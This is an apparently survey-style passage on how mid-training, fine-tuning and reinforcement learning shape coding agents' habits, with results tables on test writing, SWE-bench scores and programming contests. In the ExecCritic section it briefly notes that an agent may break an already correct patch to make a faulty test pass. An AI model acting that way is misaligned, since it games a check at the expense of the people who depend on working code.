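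Practice on combinations also seems to matter outside artificial tasks. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning on separate mathematical skills usually brought each above 69% accuracy, but the models still struggled with problems that required two skills at once. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained ordinary reasoning models on pairs of problems in which the second can't be solved without the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model trained this way reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after training on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%.

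#### Equal scores, unequal prospects

*Select and Improve* (Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman, 2026) varied the fine-tuning and kept the reinforcement learning the same. The problems used modular arithmetic with relabelled numbers. In half of them, the model had to find the result from a starting number, and in the other half it had to find the starting number from the result. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on solutions that worked forwards, solutions that worked backwards, or a mixture.

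After fine-tuning and before reinforcement learning, all three copies scored about 80%. After GRPO on longer problems, the forwards-only copy levelled off at about 60% on those problems and the backwards-only copy at about 50%, while the mixed copy reached at least 95%. The mixed copy had learned to pick the method that suited each problem. The scores after fine-tuning could not have predicted these differences.

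Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw no new methods appear during reinforcement learning, while Yuan and colleagues concluded that new skills do appear. The disagreement is partly about words. Yuan and colleagues count applying one known function after another as a new skill, whereas Krishnamurthy and colleagues count doing more steps of a known method as an improvement.

### Four starting points for one agent

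In *Kimi-Dev*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison with a real coding model. They trained Qwen2.5-72B-Base in three stages, which were mid-training on about 150 billion tokens, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and reinforcement learning. About half of the mid-training tokens came from GitHub, and the rest were synthetic examples of reasoning and agent work. In the two later stages, the model followed a fixed workflow of finding the relevant files and then writing a patch or a test, rather than using tools freely.

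The researchers started from four saved versions of the model: the base model and the versions saved after mid-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They then trained each one to imitate the same Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent rollouts, varying the number of rollouts from zero to 5,016.

The model trained with reinforcement learning did best in nearly every case. With $2^{23}$ tokens of rollouts, it matched the base model's best score, which took 48 times as many tokens ($1.5 \times 2^{28}$). But most of that advantage came before reinforcement learning. With at least 200 rollouts to imitate, the mid-trained model adapted about as well as the two later ones. With no rollouts, the fine-tuned model beat the one trained with reinforcement learning, perhaps because reinforcement learning had fitted the latter too closely to the fixed workflow.

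The design covers only one path through the stages. It has no version with reinforcement learning but no mid-training, so it can't show how much reinforcement learning would have added on its own.

#### Better first patches

Yang and colleagues also measured where in a rollout the improvement occurred. They used another model to find the point where the agent had finished its first patch but not yet tested it, then checked whether that patch would have passed. The counts below cover three attempts at each of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, after training on all 5,016 rollouts.

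| Starting point | First patch passes | Net gain from later work | Final passes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Base model | 484 | 94 | 578 |
| After reinforcement learning | 605 | 113 | 718 |

Of the 140 extra passes, 121 came from better first patches and 19 from testing and revising afterwards. The agent got slightly better at repair. Later work fixed 12.6% of the failing first patches, net of any it broke, compared with 9.3% before. Someone who saw the higher score and the agent's tests might easily have credited the tests with far more of the gain.

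Reinforcement learning had directly rewarded the model for writing tests that failed before a fix and passed after it, so writing tests wasn't an unrewarded habit in this case. The agent's prompt also included instructions to reproduce the bug, rerun the test and check edge cases.

A high score doesn't require reinforcement learning on software tasks. *daVinci-Dev* (2026) reports 58.5% on SWE-bench Verified for a 72-billion-parameter model with agent-style mid-training and fine-tuning, compared with 48.6% for Kimi-Dev. The two training methods differ in too many ways for the gap to show the effect of any one stage.

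### Programming contests: nearly separate contributions

Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions*, report results for all four cells using a real model. They fine-tuned the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron-3-Nano on 1.2 million solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They also ran GRPO with a reward of 1 for programs that earned full credit. The scores are percentages of the maximum on the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, with one attempt per problem.

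| | No reinforcement learning | 30 steps of reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| No added fine-tuning | 21.7 | 24.9 |
| Three passes of fine-tuning | 46.7 | 48.7 |

Here the order hardly matters. Reinforcement learning adds 3.2 points without the fine-tuning and 2.0 after it, while fine-tuning adds 25.0 or 23.8.

The amounts of training were too unequal to conclude that fine-tuning is ten times as powerful as reinforcement learning. Thirty steps of reinforcement learning used about 31,000 attempts, while three passes of fine-tuning used 3.6 million examples. The fine-tuning also depended on a teacher model that itself scored 55.3%. When Ficek and colleagues fine-tuned a larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra, its score rose from 45.5% to 50.7% with solutions from that teacher and to 59.4% with solutions from a stronger one, GLM-5.2. Part of the gain from fine-tuning is therefore due to the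 teacher's own training, which probably included reinforcement learning.

A model's label can also omit earlier training stages. Ficek and colleagues describe the larger model as trained without reinforcement learning for competitive programming, but its starting checkpoint had already been trained by reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

#### More attempts at the same problem

Sampling more programs raised scores as much as training did. The table gives scores out of 600. Scores for 200 attempts use the best result on each subtask.

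| Nemotron-3-Nano | One attempt | 200 attempts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the added training | 130 | 272 |
| After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 291 | 461 |

The added training raised the score by 161 points with one attempt and by 189 with 200 attempts, so the starting model didn't catch up when given more attempts, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments. Nearly all of the single-attempt gain came from training the model to imitate a stronger one, and models trained that way kept their advantage in Yue and colleagues' experiments too.

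Ficek and colleagues then added a procedure that submits ten programs, uses the resulting scores to write better ones, and repeats this for five rounds. It raised the smaller model's score from 291 to 468 points, a gain of 177, compared with 161 from all the training. The larger model attempted the 2026 olympiad problems live with a version of this procedure and scored 535.4, above the best human contestant's 498.27. Comparing that score with a single attempt by an earlier model would credit training with much of the improvement that came from the procedure.

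### Software agents in 2026

In the most detailed comparison so far for software agents, *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave Nemotron 3.5 Lightning up to 500 billion tokens of mid-training, then applied identical fine-tuning to versions with and without it. Mid-training raised the final score from 60.7% to 64.5% on SWE-bench Verified and from 55.8% to 62.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual.

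About 10% of the mid-training data consisted of agent rollouts, which the researchers included partly to teach the model to test its changes and recover from failures. The rest was mostly natural data such as repositories and pull requests. In a shorter experiment with 100 billion tokens, the score on SWE-bench Verified after fine-tuning was 59.7% without mid-training, 60.5% with mid-training on natural data alone, and 63.5% with rollouts included. Most of the gain thus came from the rollouts. A developer who started reinforcement learning from such a model couldn't attribute its habit of testing changes to the reward.

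Singhal and colleagues also ran 20 steps of GRPO from both versions. On SWE-bench Verified, the mid-trained model went from 63.2% to 63.0% and the other from 61.2% to 60.4%. They point out that 20 steps are too few to measure a gain. They also kept only prompts on which both models sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed. This removed every task that only the mid-trained model could learn from, so the experiment was unlikely to reveal one of the main ways mid-training might help.

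Each of these experiments is a single run, so differences of a point or two mean little. The model without mid-training scored 59.7% in one evaluation and 61.2% in a second with more attempts. Mid-training raised a larger model's score on Datacurve's DeepSWE benchmark from 11.7% to 15.7% but lowered its score on SWE-Bench Pro from 53.9% to 51.8%.

*SWE-growth* (2026) tested fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately in two rounds of training. In each round, every version began from the same checkpoint. In the first round, fine-tuning alone beat reinforcement learning alone on SWE-Bench Pro. In the second, reinforcement learning alone came close to the full method, and fine-tuning alone fell behind. The value of each stage changed between rounds because the model itself had changed, much as in the invented table.

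### Agents with unknown pretraining data

The idea of an edge of competence, developed on synthetic problems, also applies fairly easily to coding agents, because a developer can find that edge by sampling the starting model, without knowing what it was trained on. Yang and colleagues did roughly this when they set aside tasks that the model failed in all 16 attempts and brought them back once it had improved.

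The exposure threshold is much harder to apply. Nobody outside the company can count how often the training data of a model like Kimi K2.5 shows a developer running tests, and even the company would have to decide whether a tutorial, a build log and an agent rollout count equally. The 1% figure also comes from a tiny model trained only on arithmetic stories. Still, public code and documentation contain so much about testing that a modern coding model has almost certainly been trained on examples of its basic steps. If the synthetic results carry over to such models, reinforcement learning would be teaching them to combine those steps and use them at the right time, rather than inventing them.

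Coding also differs from these problems in ways that could change the results. A coding agent can run its program, read the error and try again, while the models in the synthetic studies had no tools and usually failed the whole problem after one mistake. A reward for the final patch covers a long sequence of reading, editing and checking, so coding tasks may already provide the practice in combining skills that Yuan and colleagues had to add deliberately. But long sequences also make successes rare, so the agent depends more on what it learned in earlier training.

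A developer could test this for one habit, running tests, without examining the pretraining data. Singhal and colleagues already exclude tool output from the training loss, so the model reads it without learning to write it. The developer could also exclude test commands from the loss when mid-training and fine-tuning one copy of a model, train a second copy normally, and then give both the same reinforcement learning. If the first copy rarely ran tests before reinforcement learning but ran them as often as the second afterwards, the reward would have been enough to establish the habit without demonstrations to imitate. If it never caught up, much of what developers now credit to reinforcement learning would be due to the demonstrations.

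## Does writing tests help? A study of 5,000 agent runs

An agent that writes more tests after training, as Cursor says of Composer, has picked up a habit, but the habit may have little to do with how many bugs it fixes. To learn how useful tests are, someone has to change how often an agent writes them and see whether it then solves more or fewer tasks. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, did this with models that had finished training. (This is a different Chen from those in the earlier studies.)

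The researchers first examined six models' attempts at the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. All six used mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that gives the model a command shell and no special testing tools. The researchers counted a test whenever the agent created a Python file with a name typical of tests, such as one starting with `test_`.

| Model | Tasks with a new test file (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
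|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0 | 74.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6 | 74.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4 | 60.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6 | 63.4 |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6 | 61.0 |

The three models that most often wrote test files solved the fewest tasks. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show that test files do harm. But GPT-5.2 wrote test files on only 12 tasks, compared with 418 for Claude, and still came within 2.6 points of Claude.

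Many of the files were closer to experiments than to tests. A test normally contains assertions, which are lines that raise an error unless some condition holds, such as `assert result == expected`. The five models that regularly wrote test files produced 8,796 assertions but 44,196 print statements that display a value. The agent has to judge for itself whether printed output is right, so it can easily miss a mistake if it has misunderstood the bug. More than half of the assertions required one exact value. Only 3.5% to 9.2%, depending on the model, checked for a range, an approximate value or an expected error.

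### Asking for tests and forbidding them

In its original runs, DeepSeek solved 63% of the tasks on which it wrote a test file and 40% of the others. This 23-point difference does not by itself show that writing test files helped.

Chen and colleagues then changed the instructions, telling GPT-5.2 and Gemini to write at least one new test file per task, and Kimi and DeepSeek not to write any new test files or scripts. The table shows the share of tasks on which each model switched as instructed and how many of the 500 tasks it solved.

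| Model | Instruction | Switched (%) | Solved before | Solved after | Value of a test file (points) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2 | 359 | 359 | 0.0 (−3.0 to 3.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8 | 371 | 366 | −2.8 (−9.5 to 3.9) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0 | 317 | 304 | 3.9 (−1.8 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6 | 300 | 291 | 2.4 (−3.0 to 7.9) |

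The last column is a rough estimate calculated from their results:

$$\text{value of a test file} = \frac{\text{change in share of tasks solved}}{\text{change in share of tasks with a new test file}}.$$

For Kimi, the share of tasks with a new test file fell by a net 67.4 points (a few tasks switched the other way), and the share solved fell by 2.6 points. Dividing 2.6 by 67.4 gives 0.039, or 3.9 points per task affected. The ranges come from the study's 95% confidence intervals, and the estimate assumes that the instructions affected success only through test files. None of the four changes in tasks solved is statistically significant.

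DeepSeek's apparent 23-point benefit therefore shrinks to about 2 points. One likely reason is that some of its original runs went wrong for reasons unrelated to testing, and so produced neither a test file nor a working patch. On the 54 tasks where it wrote no test file under either set of instructions, the number it solved still rose from 22 the first time to 30 the second.

The same bias can affect GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task. This removes differences in task difficulty but not the effect of runs that go wrong early, so training could reinforce test writing even if the tests contributed nothing.

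The results are also compatible with a small real benefit. The 4.2-point advantage that Ye and colleagues found for self-checking falls inside the ranges for Kimi and DeepSeek, but outside the range for GPT-5.2 and narrowly outside the one for Gemini. Training can reinforce a habit whose benefit is too small to show up in an experiment with 500 tasks, because small effects add up over many tasks. Even a 2-point benefit could be enough.

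GPT-5.2's total stayed the same because it solved 27 new tasks and no longer solved 27 others. Tests may have helped the agent with some bugs and misled it on others. But agents solve somewhat different tasks each time they run, even with the same prompt. Chen and colleagues ran each version only once, so we can't tell how many of the 54 changes were related to tests.

The effect on token use and model calls was much clearer. Without new test files, Kimi read 49% fewer tokens per task and made 35% fewer calls to the model. GPT-5.2 wrote 20% more tokens when it had to add tests. Under a length penalty like Composer 2's, tests that use this many tokens would have to raise the success rate noticeably for a model to keep writing them as training continues.

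### What the count leaves out

An agent can check its work without creating a test file, by running the project's existing tests or typing a few lines of Python into the shell. Chen and colleagues' rule counts neither. Kimi and DeepSeek could still run existing tests after the instructions changed. The experiment therefore measures what new test files add to other kinds of checking, and an agent that couldn't check its work at all might do much worse.

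The count also depends heavily on the exact rule. In an earlier version of the paper, GPT-5.2's rate was 0.6% and it switched on 64.4% of tasks, compared with 2.4% and 93.2% in the revision. The numbers of solved tasks and tokens didn't change, so the researchers apparently counted the same runs differently.

The first table also does not show what the models do entirely unprompted, because mini-SWE-agent's default prompt recommends testing edge cases. Some of the difference between Kimi and GPT-5.2 may come from how literally each follows that advice.

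The faults in SWE-bench Verified probably make tests look less useful than they are. A model that has memorized the fix gains little from testing it, and an agent's own tests can't reveal the unstated function names that some hidden tests require.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) used a broader measure on the same benchmark, counting every step spent on validation, including runs of existing tests and scripts that reproduce the bug. In 9,374 runs by 19 agents, the agents that spent a larger share of their steps on validation tended to solve more tasks (rank correlation 0.50). However, the agents' models range from Claude 3 Opus to Claude Opus 4.5, and newer models may both validate more and write better patches. One agent, built on ByteDance's Doubao model, solved 78.5% of the tasks while spending 0.1% of its steps on validation.

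### Good tests and bad tests

Counting tests doesn't distinguish good tests from misleading ones. To separate the two, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ExecCritic*, had one agent write a test and another fix the bug. The second agent couldn't change the test, but could revise its patch up to five times if the test failed. The researchers kept this repair agent the same and varied only the source of the tests. They called a test valid if it failed on the original code and passed with the developers' fix.

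| Source of the test | Valid tests (%) | Bugs fixed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| No test | – | 61.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 22.2 | 57.3 |
| The same model, trained to write tests | 62.2 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8 | 65.3 |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | 100 (by definition) | 69.4 |

Bad tests led to worse results than no tests, even though they came with extra chances to revise. The harness discarded any test that passed on the buggy code, but a test that fails on the buggy code can also fail on a correct fix. An agent that has already fixed the bug may then break its patch to make the test pass.

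The repair agent in this table was the same Qwen model. It could fix 61.2% of the bugs but write valid tests for only 22.2% of them. Some of its failures came from not knowing the required submission format, since imitating another model's rollouts raised the share with valid tests to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning then raised it to 62.2%. The reward was zero for invalid tests and highest for valid tests that also distinguished correct patches from incorrect ones. Reinforcement learning without the imitation stage made little progress. In this case, developers had to reward good tests explicitly, after demonstrations had made them common enough to reinforce. The researchers didn't test whether rewarding only the final patch would have taught the same skill.

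Imperfect tests can still be useful if an agent doesn't rely on a single one. *REAgent* (Kuang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that turns a bug report into a detailed specification, writes a patch from it, and scores the patch by the share of ten generated test scripts it passes. When the researchers replaced the tests with a language model's opinion, the share of bugs fixed fell by an average of 7.67 percentage points across two models and three benchmarks. Yet only 30% to 56% of the test scripts were correct by the last round of revisions. A test that every patch fails doesn't change which patch scores highest, so a few good tests among the ten can be enough to pick the right one.

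Part of REAgent's gain, though, came simply from producing more patches that could be applied to the code at all. Without the tests, the share that could be applied fell by nearly 25 percentage points, and running almost anything would catch many of those failures. Kuang and colleagues also sampled only 100 tasks per benchmark, so the average is more reliable than any single comparison.

More instructions about testing don't reliably produce better tests. In *TDAD (2026)*, researchers told Qwen3-Coder-30B to follow test-driven development, which means writing tests before the code. The agent solved 31% of 100 tasks with or without the instruction, but the share of existing tests that its patches broke rose from 6.08% to 9.94%. When the researchers also told it which existing tests its changes might affect, that share fell to 1.82%, and the agent solved 29% of the tasks. A survey, *Test-Driven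 Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models (2026)*, notes that the breakage figures are shares of tests, not tasks. A few patches that each broke many tests could account for much of the difference.

#### What a passing test is worth

Newer models almost always run tests, but their tests still miss mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, sequences of 20 requests on the same codebase. The agents ran tests on 97% of requests. When their own tests passed, 8.3% of submissions still failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

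The two figures were bound to be close, since most submissions presumably followed a passing test. They also leave out mistakes that agents corrected after an earlier test failed, so they don't show that testing achieved nothing. They do show that a passing test didn't guarantee correct code. An outside check helped more. When the researchers told agents only that a request had failed and let them try one repair, the share of sequences completed rose from 51% to 59%.

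### Rewarding the way an agent debugs

A developer could reward good debugging directly instead of hoping that it emerges. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* describes a method in which the model compares its own failed attempts at the same task and judges which attempt looked in the right part of the code, gathered useful evidence and made sensible edits. The better attempts gain up to 0.15 in reward and the worse ones lose up to 0.15, so the model can learn even when every attempt in a group fails.

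On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the success rate of Qwen3-14B from 31.0% to 33.2% after 270 training steps, and from 32.1% to 34.7% after 400. Qwen3-32B improved from 34.4% to 35.5%. As a control, the researchers gave the 14-billion-parameter model random bonuses in the same range, and it scored 30.9%. (They randomised only the bonus and kept the reward for passing the hidden tests, so this isn't the fully shuffled control that coding agents still lack.)

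The bonus hardly changed how often the agent tested after an edit, so more testing can't explain much of the improvement. The judging model is also given the developers' fix, so it can give higher scores to attempts that edit the right place. Some of the improvement may therefore come from information about the answers to the training tasks, and the random control can't rule this out.

The runs without the bonus used the same training software as DeepSWE-Preview, tasks from the same collection, and starting models from the same family. After training on the outcome reward alone, the 14-billion-parameter agent ran tests only 0.75 times per attempt on average. This is a reason to doubt that this kind of training reliably produces an agent that always looks for tests, although the model is smaller than DeepSWE-Preview and the researchers may have counted tests narrowly.

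### Which stage of training taught the habit?

The six models in Chen and colleagues' study had the same harness, tasks and default prompt, so most of the gap between 2.4% and 98.6% must come from the models. Mehtiyev and Assunção also found that a model's validation habits change little across tasks and harnesses. Strong agents spent 35% to 37% of their steps on validation whether the fix was small or large. The same model took 18.2 validation steps per run in one harness and 20.0 in another, although one harness had a 350-character prompt and the other a 5,602-character prompt. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories (2026)* reports a similar pattern in 143,209 runs, where agents with nearly equal success rates worked in consistently different ways.

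The obvious explanation for such differences is how developers trained the models, though any stage of training could be responsible. Kimi may have learned to write tests by imitating rollouts full of test files. GPT-5.2 may have been penalised for long attempts during training, or it may check its work in its reasoning rather than in the shell. It made fewer than half as many calls per task as Kimi but wrote about four times as much text in each one. Chen and colleagues studied only finished models, so their results can't show which of these explanations is right or whether reinforcement learning made test writing more or less common.

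Repeating the prompt experiment on checkpoints from a single training run would give a better answer. At each checkpoint, researchers could measure how often the agent writes tests and how many fewer tasks it solves when forbidden to write them. If both numbers rise during reinforcement learning, the agent is learning to get more out of its tests. If it writes more tests but solves just as many tasks without them, test writing has become more common without becoming useful.
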